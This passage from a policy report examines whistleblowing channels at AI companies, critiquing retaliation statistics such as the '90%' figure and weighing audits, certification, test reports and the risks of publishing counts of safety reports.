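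The cases that become public are a poor sample. AIWI reviewed more than 70 and published 22, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous sources who had spoken to journalists. All six named people had tried internal channels first, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. This doesn't show that internal channels usually fail or that going public usually works, because reports that companies deal with properly and public warnings that everyone ignores rarely become case studies.

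Comparing companies by their number of cases has the same weakness. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. These counts may reflect how the companies behave, but they may also reflect how many journalists cover them and how many of their employees are willing to talk.

### The 90% figure

AIWI has given two figures for the share of retaliation cases that involve people who reported internally. In December 2025 it wrote 95%, citing cases documented by the SEC. A month later it wrote "over 90%", citing research by Kohn and colleagues.

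The later figure comes from a paper by Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who represented OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers, and legal staff at his firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* reports a study of retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts over eight years. The firm uses the result to argue that Congress should extend Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report only inside their company. The figure suits that argument because it suggests the law leaves out the people who most often need it.

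This figure covers only people who were already in a retaliation case and leaves out everyone who reported and came to no harm. An employee therefore can't use it to judge how dangerous it is to report, or conclude that she would face a 90% chance of retaliation.

Suppose 1,000 people blow the whistle, 950 internally and 50 directly to a regulator. If 2% of each group end up in a retaliation case, 19 of the 20 cases (95%) involve internal reporters. If 40% of each group do, the share is still 95% (380 of 400). An employee would care a lot whether the risk is 2% or 40%, but can't learn that from the 95% figure.

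The number of cases could also understate the risk of retaliation, since many people who suffer it never sue. Both laws deal mainly with fraud and other financial misconduct, so the cases may be a poor guide to what happens to someone who reports a dangerous model.

AIWI's advice to see a lawyer before reporting internally is still good, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and a confidential report to a regulator may never reach the employer.

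AIWI's SEC figure, which it uses to show that most people try internal channels first, also needs correcting. AIWI says three-quarters of award recipients had done so. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis's summary of the SEC's 2021 report, only about 60% of recipients were current or former insiders, and over 75% of those insiders had either raised the problem internally or known that the company was already aware of it. That comes to roughly 45% of all recipients, including some who may never have reported anything internally.

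To estimate the risk of reporting concerns at a particular AI company, an outsider would need to know how many people had done so and how many of them later complained of retaliation or left, but only the company has those numbers.

### Audits, certificates and test reports

An outside examiner could see evidence that a company won't publish. There are several ways to do this, each with its own blind spot.

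| Method | What the examiner would do | What it could show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Read a sample of case files and interview people who reported | Whether the company met its deadlines, followed the evidence and protected people | Lawyers may withhold files, and reporters may refuse to talk |
| Certification | Compare procedures, training and records with a standard | Whether the system has the parts it needs | A complete system may still be one that staff don't trust |
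| Test reports | Send invented reports through the channel | How fast the company replies, who learns the sender's name and where the report goes | No manager has a real reason to retaliate |

Of these, only an audit could help show whether three reports reflect three problems or thirty. Suppose an auditor finds ten skipped tests in the company's launch records, and staff had reported only one of them. That suggests a reporting rate of about a tenth, so three reports would point to roughly thirty problems. The estimate would be rough, because auditors mostly find breaches that leave records, while staff may know about pressure from a manager who put nothing in writing.

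An auditor could also confirm what a private policy contains without releasing the text. For example, Google could let an auditor read its internal rules and announce whether they include the deadlines Google has claimed.

Test reports would suit narrower questions. For example, OpenAI's policy does not specify whether skipping a test counts as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. With the board's permission, and without telling the people who run the hotline, an examiner could report an invented case and see how Compliance classified it. The examiner would have to write the report so that nobody wrongly accused a real employee, and reveal the exercise before it wasted much of the investigators' time.

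Confidentiality would limit any outside assessment, especially an audit. People who reported in confidence may not want a stranger to read their files, so the auditor should ask them first or work from files without names. The company might also withhold its lawyers' notes. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is an example of a partial solution. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text and let it comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. METR disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that Anthropic had reviewed its text before publication, though Anthropic changed nothing. An auditor of a reporting channel could likewise publish a list of what the company refused to show it.

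No AI company is known to have accepted any of these examinations of its reporting channel. All nine companies scored 0 for independent certification in the 2026 index. Anthropic has come closest, by promising external reviews of compliance with its reporting policy. The company says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints part of the board, has been able since April 2026 to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, but this power does not cover the reporting channel.

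Secrecy alone is not a convincing reason for a company to refuse outside testing of its hotline. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Since OpenAI allowed this, it can probably let someone test its hotline too.

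### Could published figures do harm?

Counts of reports could mislead the public. If OpenAI announced that its staff had raised 30 safety concerns and xAI announced none, some journalists would describe OpenAI as the more dangerous company, even if its staff were just less afraid to speak. Managers would have a reason to discourage reports or call them something else. At Anthropic, for example, staff can now ask informally about a possible breach, and a company that wanted a low total could leave such questions out of its count.

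Companies could reduce this problem by publishing their definitions along with the numbers. They could also count informal questions separately, give figures for several years and include the results of a staff survey. Some headlines would still be wrong, but readers, who now have only the companies' assurances, would have the information to correct them.

The risk to individuals is more serious. If a company with a four-person biological testing team published "one report about biological testing, confirmed, third quarter", the team's manager could probably guess who had sent it. The company could avoid this by publishing once a year, delaying the figures and giving small numbers as a range, such as "one to four". It could also ask the person who reported before publishing a summary of their case. GAO notes that US agencies generally consult whistleblowers when acting as a witness might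 identify them.

These precautions make the figures less informative. If a company published only a combined total of 40 reports, nobody could tell whether two or twenty of them were about dangerous models. Reporting AI safety cases separately, as a range, would keep most of the useful information, since readers could still tell "one to four" from none or from thirty. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual statistics, but they have so many employees that a total reveals little confidential information. At a developer with a few hundred staff, even a range might reveal too much, in which case an auditor could review the numbers and publish only a judgement.
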